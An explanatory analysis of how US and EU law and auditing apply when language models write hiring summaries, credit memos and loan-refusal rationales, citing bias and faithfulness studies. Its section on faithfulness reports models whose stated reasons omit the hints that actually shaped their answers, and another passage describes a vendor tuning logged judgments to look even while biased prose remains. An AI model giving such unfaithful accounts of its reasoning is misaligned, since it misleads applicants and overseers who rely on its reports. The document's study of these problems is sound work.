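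Both studies tested models that are now about two years old, so their percentages are weak evidence about products on sale today. Even with newer models, a name swap detects only differences caused by the name. If a model emphasizes every career gap, and more women than men have gaps, swapping the names will reveal no difference even though the summaries put women at a disadvantage. The impact ratio is meant to detect that kind of disadvantage.

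### Coding the content

An auditor who wants to know how summaries differ has to code them. The auditor first lists features to check, such as whether and where a summary mentions a career gap, how it words the gap, and which qualifications it leaves out. Then either coders who do not know the applicant's group mark each text, or software counts words from a prepared list, and the auditor compares the results across groups.

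The most detailed example comes from social care. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) made male and female versions of social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and the other two models were older ones included for comparison.

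Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences in themes or individual words, but Gemma showed many. Its summaries of men used about 5% more words for physical health and 8% more for mental health, although the source texts differed only in gender. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned "subsequent health complications".

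Rickman also searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms to check whether the models had invented diagnoses, and found only 18 cases. The differences therefore came mainly from what Gemma left out of women's summaries. An auditor who checked only whether each sentence was true would have missed those differences.

Tone was harder to measure. Two standard sentiment measures had a correlation of only 0.09, and longer summaries scored as more positive on one but more negative on the other. Rickman discarded a third because it gave different scores to the original male and female texts, which meant the measure itself was sensitive to gender. Both remaining measures showed that Gemma wrote more negatively about men. In hiring, that would count against men, but in care it could help them, because people receive services according to need. An auditor can't tell who a difference in tone harms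 without knowing how the text will be used.

Using human coders also has problems. *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (2025) describes open-ended answers as far more challenging to evaluate than fixed choices, with metrics likely to depend on context. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people which of two biased patterns in AI decisions more urgently needed review. Participants often considered whether a pattern seemed true of the group, and judged this by their own stereotypes. When simulated women were more likely than simulated men to sound an alarm at a stranger, one participant objected to the portrayal and another found it realistic. Coding a summary for a specific feature is a narrower task, but a coder asked whether a description is "fair" could easily rely on stereotypes too.

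Even good coding of a text can't measure how the text affects decisions. Rickman argues that Gemma's omissions could lead to women receiving less care, which is plausible, but the study did not measure any care worker's decisions.

### Measuring what readers decide

The remaining option is to count the decisions people make after reading the text. The auditor gives recruiters the summaries, records whom they would interview, and calculates each group's selection rate. The auditor can then compute the usual impact ratio from the recruiters' decisions instead of the tool's output. A second set of recruiters, assigned at random, should read the original résumés. Otherwise the auditor cannot separate the effect of the summaries from the recruiters' own preferences or from real differences between applicants.

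Of the four methods, this one comes closest to measuring what applicants care about, but it is also the most expensive. An auditor needs nearly 400 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between interview rates of 50% and 40% at the usual 5% significance level. If the auditor uses live applications and a group makes up 2% of applicants, reaching that number takes more than 19,000 applications. The auditor needs even more if the same recruiter makes several of the decisions, because those decisions are not independent.

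The result would not clearly satisfy the New York rule either. AGORA's copy of the rule, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, uses selection rates for cases where the tool "selects candidates" or classifies them, but here the recruiter does the selecting. The reader test gives little information about why a ratio is low, so an auditor would also need to code the summaries before telling the vendor what to change.

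### An invented example

Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply for payroll jobs, and the employer's model writes a summary of each one. An auditor asks the model for a yes or no on every applicant, marks which summaries mention career gaps, and records whom the recruiters interview after reading only the summaries.

| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 | |
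| Model answers "yes" | 100 (50%) | 98 (49%) | 0.98 |
| Applicant has a career gap | 50 (25%) | 100 (50%) | |
| Summary mentions the gap | 20 (10%) | 80 (40%) | |
| Recruiter offers an interview | 92 (46%) | 68 (34%) | 0.74 |

The recruiters interview half of the applicants whose summaries mention no gap and a tenth of those whose summaries mention one. That is 60 of 120 and 8 of 80 for women, and 90 of 180 and 2 of 20 for men.

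The model's forced yes-or-no answers show near parity, but the ratio of interview rates falls well below four-fifths. Both results can hold because the model gives career gaps little weight when it answers yes or no but still mentions them in its summaries. The recruiters see only the summaries, and they give the gaps a lot of weight. At least 30 of the women who got a yes from the model did not get an interview, and an audit of the forced answers would miss them.

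The women's ratio is lower because more women have gaps and because the model mentions 80% of women's gaps but only 40% of men's. If it mentioned 40% for both, the recruiters would interview 84 women and the ratio would rise to 0.91. If it mentioned 80% for both, they would still interview 68 women, but the ratio would pass the four-fifths rule at 0.81 because the number of men interviewed would fall to 84.

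A name swap could detect the unequal mentions of gaps if the model is reacting to names. It would miss them if the model mentions only long gaps and women's gaps tend to be longer. It would also miss the effect of more women having gaps.

The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Recruiters who read the full résumés would see every gap, including the 30 men's gaps that the summaries left out, and might reject even more people. Only a comparison with those recruiters could show how much of the difference the summaries caused.

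### Logging a judgment beside the prose

A regulator could try to avoid these difficulties by requiring the system to keep a structured record for every summary it writes. The record might hold a recommendation from a fixed list, such as "advance", "unsure" or "do not advance", and a rating for each of the employer's criteria. Auditors could then calculate selection rates from real applications each year and compare products. This would add little work, since a language model can fill in a form as easily as it writes a paragraph.

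The logged judgment may not match the text. In the invented example, a log of the model's answers would give a ratio of 0.98 and would not show the gaps. The findings on forced verdicts suggest that this is a realistic risk, since a model may invent a score on demand, and its scores may change when it also has to explain them. A vendor would also have a reason to widen the mismatch by adjusting the model until the logged judgments came out even and leaving the prose as it was.

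If a model writes its judgment before the summary, the two will tend to agree, because a language model generates each word based on the text before it. But recording the judgment first might also change the summary, turning a fairly neutral one into an argument for that judgment. If the model writes the summary first, the judgment is less likely to shape it, but may still differ from the conclusion a recruiter would draw from the summary.

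To test whether summaries match the logged recommendations, an auditor can ask people who have not seen the log to read a sample and say which recommendation each summary implies. The auditor then compares their answers with the log for each group. If readers find women's summaries more negative than the log and men's about the same, the summaries contain a bias that the log doesn't show. This test requires the employer to keep the exact text the recruiter saw and the recruiter's decision. Nghiem and colleagues warn against auditing only the factual sentences, where their models were stable, and skipping the evaluative one.

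A structured record would be worth requiring if it included the summary text and the recruiter's decision. Auditors could use it as an easy first check and to choose summaries for closer reading. Without the text and the decision, it would mostly measure how well the model fills in forms. Vendors in New York are unlikely to adopt it voluntarily, because a logged recommendation looks much more like "simplified output" than the summary does, and keeping one could bring a product under the law when its coverage would otherwise be doubtful.

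## What changes in credit when a model writes a memo instead of a score?

A lender that replaces credit scores with written memos no longer has to follow a few rules about scores, but most US credit law still applies. Unlike New York's hiring law, which makes every duty depend on one definition, federal credit law attaches different duties to different definitions, so a memo can meet one definition but not another.

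Suppose a mortgage lender has been buying a score for each applicant from a credit bureau. A language model now reads the application, bank statements and the bureau's record of past debts, and writes a memo for the loan officer who makes the decision. One memo reads: "Her salary covers the payments comfortably. Fourteen months without work and two late card payments make her recent record hard to judge, so I would ask for a larger deposit."

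### Credit scores

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal statute, regulates credit bureaus and other companies that report on people, along with the businesses that use their reports. In the U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers*, the Act defines a credit score as "a numerical value or a categorization derived from a statistical tool or modeling system" that a lender uses to predict credit behaviour such as default. The definition depends on both the output's form and its use.

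A consumer who asks a bureau for a score must receive the score, the range of possible scores, the date and the main factors that lowered it. A lender that uses a score for a loan on a home with one to four units must provide this information even if the consumer doesn't ask, along with a notice explaining what a score is. The notice describes a score as "a computer generated summary", which would fit the memo fairly well, but who gets the notice depends on the narrower definition of a score.

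The memo contains no number, and "hard to judge" barely counts as a category. If it had ended with "high risk", the applicant could argue that this was a categorization and that the language model was a statistical tool. She would probably still lose, because the definition excludes the rating of an automated underwriting system that considers more than credit information, such as the size of the down payment, and "any other elements of the underwriting process or underwriting decision". A score of "62 out of 100" from the same model reading the same documents would probably fall outside the definition too.

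The lender's duty therefore depends mainly on whether it still uses the bureau's score. If the bureau's record includes a score and the model reads it, the lender arguably uses the score even if the memo never mentions it. If the lender keeps scores out of the model's input, the duty ends, and the applicant no longer receives a list of the factors that lowered hers. (The European Union's highest court took a different approach in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which turned on how heavily lenders rely on a score.)

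### Consumer reports and the Eightfold suit

The FCRA's definition of a consumer report does not depend on format. The U.S. Code defines it as "any written, oral, or other communication of any information" by a consumer reporting agency. The information must bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, and it must be used, expected to be used or collected as a factor in deciding eligibility for credit, insurance or employment. The memo's content and purpose easily fit this definition.

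The harder condition is that a consumer reporting agency must have written the memo. Such an agency is a business or cooperative that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to provide reports to third parties. A lender whose own model writes memos for its staff is not reporting to a third party, so those memos are not consumer reports. A vendor that gathers information on borrowers and sells memos to lenders probably is a consumer reporting agency. Many lenders will fall between these two cases, for example by sending their own files to a vendor's model and getting memos back.

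A vendor that does qualify might have to disclose more if it writes a memo than if it produces a score. A consumer has a right to request everything in her file except "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors". She could therefore read the memo's remark about late payments and dispute it if it was wrong, but the agency might treat a sentence saying she will default as a "predictor" and withhold it.

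A lawsuit over hiring software is testing how far the FCRA's definition of a consumer report reaches. On January 20, 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI in a California state court. Eightfold sells large employers, including Microsoft and PayPal, tools for assessing applicants. According to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold secretly compiles dossiers on applicants and scores their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, and that both the dossiers and the scores are consumer reports under the FCRA and a similar California law. They also allege, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026), that the company draws on profiles of more than a billion workers and infers applicants' attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes.

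The applicants object that Eightfold did not make the disclosures the FCRA requires. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that they also say applicants had no opportunity to correct inaccuracies. They do not allege bias, as the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026) points out. Claims about disclosure and correction suit written assessments because the applicants do not need selection rates or impact ratios to prove them.

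Eightfold disputes the claims and has denied that it scrapes social media. The denial could matter legally because, if the company uses only what applicants and employers give it, it can argue that it is part of the employer's own screening and not an outside agency. The applicants can reply that the definition covers businesses that evaluate information as well as those that assemble it. Neither argument depends on whether Eightfold's output is a number or a paragraph.

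The case was still unresolved in October 2026, when *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described it as testing whether AI scoring tools trigger FCRA duties. Because the statute uses one definition for employment and credit, a ruling for the applicants would also help borrowers who want to see a vendor's memo about them.

### Scored and judgmental lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974, prohibits discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B, which divides lenders' methods into two kinds. A credit scoring system "evaluates an applicant's creditworthiness mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant" and the transaction. To count as statistically sound, it must satisfy four conditions:

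- Its data must come from comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants.
- Its purpose must be to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests.
- Its developers must use accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender must revalidate it periodically and adjust it when its predictions deteriorate.

A judgmental system is any other way of evaluating an applicant. The memo falls in this category, and a bare number from the same language model would too, because nobody built the model by comparing borrowers who repaid with borrowers who did not.

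The regulation still covers a lender that evaluates applicants by judgment instead of a score. According to the CFPB's *Authority, scope and purpose*, it applies to all methods of evaluation, "whether performed judgmentally or by use of a credit scoring system". The lender must keep records of applications and notify applicants of the outcome. If it refuses an application, it must also give reasons, which a model might draft too.

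Switching from a score to a memo does tighten the rules on how the lender may use age. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* explains that a sound scoring system may award points for age, provided that applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many as the most favoured younger group. A lender using a judgmental system may consider age only when assessing something else about the particular applicant, such as whether her income will last as long as the loan. A memo could state that a 63-year-old plans to retire in two years and that her pension will cover the payments, but it could not recommend refusing her because she is 63.

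A lender can check a scoring system for this by looking at its table of points, but somebody has to read the memos to check them. Adding a memo to the score does not avoid the problem, because the lender has to apply the judgmental rule to the memo, even though the score may still use age directly.

The lender also loses an easy way to check its predictions. The CFPB suggests revalidating a scoring system by finding the delinquency rate for each range of scores. If a lender expects 3% of the 2,000 borrowers in a range to fall behind, that is 60 delinquencies, and 110 would show that something is wrong. A memo that says "hard to judge" does not imply any particular rate. The lender could group its memos by recommendation and compare the groups' delinquency rates, but it would first need to classify the text, as the auditors of résumé summaries do.

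### Bank guidance on models

Bank supervisors have their own reason to want models checked, since a bad model can lose a bank a lot of money. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method or system that draws on statistics, economics or finance to turn data into "quantitative estimates". It recommends that banks validate their models, monitor them and compare their outputs with real outcomes.

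A memo is not a quantitative estimate, so it would fall outside the definition on form alone. The guidance also excludes all generative AI, including language models, and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. A language model that returns "probability of default: 7%" is therefore out of scope, even though 7% is a quantitative estimate. If a conventional statistical model produced that figure and the language model quoted it in a memo, the conventional model would still be in scope.

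The agencies explain the exclusion only briefly, calling these models "novel and rapidly evolving". They still expect banks to control them, and say in a footnote that each bank's existing risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for tools the guidance does not cover. A bank can therefore test its memos thoroughly or hardly at all, at least until an examiner objects.

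The exclusion does not exempt a memo from lending law, including the FCRA and the ECOA. The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so the exclusion changes little for many lenders.

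The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, so examiners now have less written advice about scores as well. In the bulletin, the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. The request was still only a plan in April, and it would collect comments without itself bringing memos under the guidance.

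### The duties after the switch

For the mortgage lender in the example, the four definitions produce these results:

| Duty or expectation | After the switch to memos |
|---|---|
| Send mortgage applicants their score and the factors that lowered it | Falls away if no score goes into the model |
| Revalidate the system statistically under Regulation B | Falls away, along with the right to score age directly |
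| Follow the agencies' guidance on models, which is not binding | Falls away, because the guidance excludes generative AI |
| Avoid discrimination, keep records and notify applicants | Persists |
| Let the applicant see and dispute the assessment as a consumer report | Does not apply if the lender writes the memo itself; probably applies if a vendor gathers the information and sells the memo; unclear if a vendor only processes the lender's files |
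| Test whether the assessments are accurate | Unclear, because the agencies leave the controls to each bank |

The applicant may lose more than the table shows, because a lender can comply with the notification and record-keeping rules without testing whether its memos predict repayment.

### Changes to the discrimination rules

The duty not to discriminate remains, but since July 2026 the CFPB has interpreted it more narrowly. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", which made a lender liable for disparate impact that it could not justify. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, removed the test. Neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if they serve as proxies for protected characteristics and somebody designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

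The CFPB argued that the ECOA's text prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race and does not refer to effects. It also worried that the effects test pushed lenders to consider race when they designed their policies, and discouraged innovation. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the proposal as a whole. Many of those who opposed dropping the effects test argued that it had become more important because AI was making lending more complex.

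This matters for memos because, as with résumé summaries, a model that comments on every career gap could disadvantage women even if it treats each woman the same as a man with the same record. The effects test let borrowers challenge that disadvantage. Under the new rule, they would have to show that the lender intended it.

The CFPB had already made this change in practice. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), from the law firm Venable, notes that the agency had told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders or enforcing fair lending laws. But disparate impact is still grounds for a claim under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws (Mondaq, 2026). The mortgage lender in the example could therefore still face a claim about career gaps, while a credit card company that used the same model might not, depending on the state.

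The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in May to overturn the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend it, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), so it took effect on July 21. The parties will file briefs until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

A second rule, from May 1, removed pricing and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* page. Without this information, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a lender's memos have changed who gets these loans and why.

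### The mortgage underwriting experiment

In the best-known test of language models in lending, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) asked models whether to approve mortgage applications and at what interest rate. They used real application data and assigned each applicant a race and a credit score. As in the name-swap tests of hiring models, they compared applications that were identical except for race.

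The study's main model, GPT-4 Turbo, approved Black applicants less often than white applicants. The gap was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average credit scores and 13.3 points for those with low scores. The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants on average, or about $1,050 in the first year of a $300,000 loan. Black applicants would have needed credit scores about 52 points higher to be approved as often as white applicants.

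In an August 2025 version of the paper, the researchers found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. They also found disparities when they signalled race through names, or through cities with larger or smaller Black populations, instead of an explicit label. The models also gave older applicants worse recommendations, which would be a problem for a lender subject to the judgmental rule on age.

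The evidence suggests that the models had not detected a real difference in risk. In a separate set of actual loans, Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates. The model's recommended rates tracked those of real lenders well, and the racial gap disappeared after adjusting for credit risk, as long as the researchers did not tell the model the borrower's race. When they did, it recommended substantially higher rates for Black borrowers.

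The revised Regulation B would probably treat these results differently depending on whether the model inferred race from an explicit label, a city or a name. A lender that followed recommendations based on an explicit label would be treating applicants differently because of race, even if nobody there wanted to. A city is a neutral criterion, so a disparity that came from it would violate the regulation only if the lender had deliberately used the city as a proxy for race. A name is harder to classify because it is not a protected characteristic but may have no relevance to the loan beyond indicating race.

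When Bowen and colleagues told the model to "use no bias", the racial gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) also found racial disparities in a similar experiment with pairs of simulated applicants who differed only in race, but it cautions against relying on instructions alone to remove them.

A more recent audit, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), used 1,500 pairs of synthetic applications with the same risk-relevant details and typically Black or White names. The models made fair decisions despite biased internal processing. The fair decisions resemble the hiring results from Gao and colleagues, in which newer models no longer favoured White names. The 2024 gaps are therefore poor evidence of how a current model would decide.

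All three experiments asked for decisions or interest rates, so they provide only indirect evidence about memos. A model that approves both applicants in a pair could still describe one as "reliable" and the other as "adequate for now", and the loan officer would see only those descriptions. If a model's internal processing remains biased after its decisions have become fair, its prose is an obvious place to look for the effects. Researchers could check by asking for memos on the same pairs of applications and having loan officers decide from them.

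## Can a drafted rationale count as the reason for a decision?

A rationale that a language model drafts can serve as a lender's reason for refusing a loan only if it names what actually led to the refusal. US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse an application, whether they used a score, a memo or neither, so the duty still applies if the output format changes. Colorado's requirement to give notice of adverse outcomes is different because it applies only if the technology influenced the decision. A language model can write specific reasons in seconds, but the lender needs another way to check whether they are true.

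### What Regulation B requires

Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, which either gives the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. The reasons it gives have to be specific, and they have to include the main ones behind the refusal. A lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or say that the applicant did not reach a passing score.

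The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, also requires the lender to report the factors it "actually considered or scored" and to describe them accurately. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

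How a lender identifies the right reasons depends on whether it uses a credit scoring system, which Regulation B defines narrowly, or a judgmental one. With a scoring system, the lender can calculate them, and one method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for employment history, 30 for payment history and 50 for income, and people who just passed averaged 45, 40 and 48. She is 25 points short on employment and 10 short on payments, so employment history is the main reason for her refusal and payment history is the second. The lender must disclose a principal factor, such as the commentary's example of the age of a car, even if she wouldn't understand how it relates to repayment.

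With a judgmental system, the lender must draw its reasons from the parts of the applicant's record "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". A lender that replaces its scorecard with memos therefore can't take its reasons from the score calculation and has to rely on what the loan officer looked at. If a lender combines scoring with an officer's judgment, the reasons must come from whichever stage the applicant failed, or from both if her score was inconclusive and an officer then refused her.

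None of these instructions fits a language model that refuses applications with no officer involved. Such a model counts as a judgmental system, but there is no "person making the decision". The general accuracy requirement still applies, and the lender has to find out which factors the model used.

### The CFPB's two circulars

The CFPB addressed a similar problem before lenders had language models to write memos. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), printed in full in the Federal Register (2022), considers lenders that cannot identify the reasons for a refusal because their algorithms are too complex. The CFPB concluded that the duty to give reasons applies "regardless of the technology used". A lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own method is no defence.

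Some lenders use a second method to explain a model's decisions afterwards. The CFPB warned in a footnote that such explanations only approximate the model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret. Someone would also have to validate a language model's explanation of a decision.

Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender that ticks the closest reason on the agency's sample checklist of common reasons does not comply if that reason is inaccurate. For instance, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender thinks the profession matters because of what it pays. "Purchasing history" would probably also be too vague for a customer whose credit limit fell because of where she shops.

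The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In the Federal Register (2025), it said it would keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the National Consumer Law Center's library still listed Circular 2022-03 as withdrawn a year later.

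The withdrawal had a limited effect, because the circulars were never binding and took their main points from Regulation B and its commentary, which still contain them. The law firm Covington's *CFPB circular on AI credit denials at odds with existing law* (2023) argued that the second circular conflicted with existing law and that the agency had issued it without public input. That objection is weak against the rule on ticking the closest reason, which the circular quoted from the regulation's appendix. It is stronger against the examples about professions and shopping, where the agency was applying general words to new cases. The footnote on validation is the greatest loss for anyone worried about drafted rationales, because the commentary has no equivalent.

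Bank examiners have since received guidance that does little to replace it. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued in November, uses a new federal term for what most people call AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework says that AI leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged but can make outcomes harder to explain, and it sets no enforceable standards.

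Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reported that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already entitles applicants to reasons, so the audits would add more than the guarantee, because an auditor could check whether those reasons are accurate.

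### The European duty to explain

The European Union's highest court has also had to decide what counts as an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that the firm had not provided it. A second court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the EU court what the firm should do in practice.

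In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give them to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

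The lawyer Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, writes that a full account of every step would not be enough either, because the explanation must be intelligible. A lender therefore could not comply just by printing several pages of a model's reasoning.

The European duty goes further than Regulation B in requiring a lender to explain how it used, for example, an applicant's employment history, where an American lender can simply list "employment history" as a reason. But the European duty covers only automated decisions. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. If an officer weighs a memo against other evidence, the European duty may not apply, but Regulation B would still require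 reasons.

### Reasons drafted before and after the decision

Suppose the lender refuses the mortgage applicant whose salary covered the mortgage payments but who had been out of work for fourteen months and had made two late card payments. The model's drafted rationale reads, "Two late card payments show difficulty managing existing credit." Whether the lender can copy that sentence into the refusal notice depends on when the officer read it and what the officer did next.

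| When the model drafts the rationale | What the officer does | What a truthful notice gives as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Reads it, checks the payment record and refuses because of the late payments | Late payments |
| Before the decision | Reads it, but refuses because of the time out of work | Time out of work |
| Before the decision | Signs it without opening the file | Whatever led the model to recommend refusal |
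| After the decision | Had already refused because of the time out of work | Time out of work |
| After the decision | Had refused on a general impression and cannot name a factor | None yet, so the officer has to review the file again |

In the first case the drafted rationale has become the officer's own reason, and the lender may use it even if something else led the model to recommend refusal. A model with the racial bias that Bowen and colleagues found in GPT-4 Turbo might have recommended approving a white applicant with the same two late payments. The notice would describe the officer's decision accurately, but the applicant could not learn of the difference in the model's recommendations.

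The third case is the hardest. The lender could argue that the officer reviewed the late payments by reading about them in the draft, but that is a generous reading of "actually reviewed". The argument is even weaker if the officer signs every draft, because the model is then effectively making the decisions. The commentary's rule on combined systems concerns scores, but it suggests that the reasons should come from the stage the applicant failed, which here is the model's recommendation. "Our software recommended refusal" would not be enough, because Regulation B rejects the equivalent statement about a failed score. The lender would have to find out why the model recommended refusal, and the draft is only the model's account of that.

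When the model drafts the reasons after the decision, it has the file and the outcome but not the officer's reasoning. It can only look for facts that would justify a refusal, and late payments are an obvious choice. If the officer refused because of the applicant's time out of work, a notice citing late payments would be specific and factually accurate but would give the wrong reason. The lender would have done much the same as ticking the closest reason on a form.

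The applicant could then waste a year paying every bill on time and be refused again for the same career gap. She would also have no reason to tell the lender that she had spent those fourteen months on a training course, or that the dates in her file were wrong.

The lender can avoid this by having the officer write down the reasons before seeing any draft. The model then only has to turn "14 months no work, too recent" into a polite sentence. Asking the officer to approve a finished draft is a weaker safeguard, because a busy officer may accept any reason that sounds sensible.

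### Whether models report what drove their answers

If the officer relies on the model, the notice can only be as accurate as the model's explanation of its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the answer. They usually test this by adding something to a question that changes the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions the addition.

Early results were poor. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues edited prompts to include a user's suggestion that a wrong answer was correct. This reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the suggestion and gave other reasons for the wrong answer.

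Another early approach was to alter the explanation. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a Claude model's written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer after researchers corrupt its reasoning, the answer probably did not depend on that reasoning.

Developers have since released reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In 2025, Anthropic found that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not acknowledge hints that had influenced them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the acknowledgement rate was as low as 25% for some types of hint.

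*Why Models Know But Don't Say* also reports a 2026 follow-up that covered 12 open-weight models and six types of hint. Based on a search for hint-related keywords, the models acknowledged the hint in their working in 87.5% of cases, but in their final answers in only 28.6%. The second figure matters more for a lender, because an officer would normally read the answer and could easily not open the working.

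Reading the model's working would probably help lenders, but the 87.5% figure may overstate honest disclosure. It is based on keyword matching, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. Anthropic's much lower figures are also a reason for caution, although differences between the models could account for some of the gap.

Other results are mixed. *Lie to Me* cites one study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models, but that study tested only hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. Another study found that a model can appear faithful and still leave out key factors. Such an omission is a serious defect in an adverse action notice, because every statement may be true while the main reason is missing.

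These experiments show that a lender should not treat a model's stated reason as accurate without checking it, but none of the figures estimates how many loan notices would be wrong. The researchers planted a single misleading hint, whereas a loan file contains dozens of facts that could each matter a little. The models tested are also older than those lenders can buy at the end of 2026.

### Why a well-written notice can be wrong

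Checking whether a notice is accurate, unlike checking whether it is specific, requires knowing how the lender reached its decision. When lenders wrote notices by ticking boxes, a vague reason such as "insufficient credit references" at least gave an examiner something to question. A language model can produce a specific reason for almost any refusal, since most people's files contain some weakness, so notices could look better while becoming less accurate.

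A lender can test the model by changing the file, similar to the Court of Justice's suggestion to tell people how different data would have affected the result. Suppose the lender runs the mortgage applicant's file 100 times, because the model's answers vary, and the model recommends refusal in 80 runs. That falls to 30 when the lender removes the time out of work, but only to 74 when it removes the late payments instead, so the time out of work matters more. If the drafted rationales mostly cite the late payments, they misstate the cause.

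This test has limits. If either problem alone would be enough for refusal, removing one at a time won't change the recommendation, so the lender also has to remove both together. Some facts are hard to remove without making the file implausible. The test explains only the model's recommendation, so the lender still needs a record of what the officer did with it.

### The comparison with human reasons

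A lender could reply that this holds models to a standard people do not meet. Loan officers also refuse applications on instinct and find reasons later, and no one checks those reasons against what went on in their heads. On this view, Regulation B requires creditors to state their actual grounds, not to explain the inner workings of whatever helped them decide.

The reply is right about the model's inner workings. The commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted, and the Court of Justice does not require it to disclose the algorithm. If an officer reads a draft, checks the file and refuses the application because of the late payments, those payments are the lender's grounds. The notice is not false just because the draft misdescribes how the model reached its recommendation.

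A drafted rationale cannot count as the reason for a decision when the officer signs without looking. The lender then has no human grounds to report, and "the factors actually considered" can only be those that influenced the model. The rationale also fails when the model writes it afterwards without knowing the officer's reasons, because the lender then reports grounds other than the actual ones. Officers sometimes misremember their reasons, but this does not justify replacing their account with the model's guess.

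The comparison with people also omits two practical differences. A lender can rerun a model on an altered file as often as it likes, without the problem of an officer remembering the first version, so it has less excuse for not checking the model's stated reasons. A model that regularly gives false reasons could also affect everyone who applies, rather than only one officer's applicants.

The duty to give reasons was also meant to influence the decision itself. Circular 2022-03, as printed in the Federal Register, cites court rulings and a Senate report for the idea that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. An officer who has to write down a reason may notice that there isn't a good one, but may never have to look for one if a model can always supply a presentable reason.

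## When does written clinical advice become a regulated medical device?

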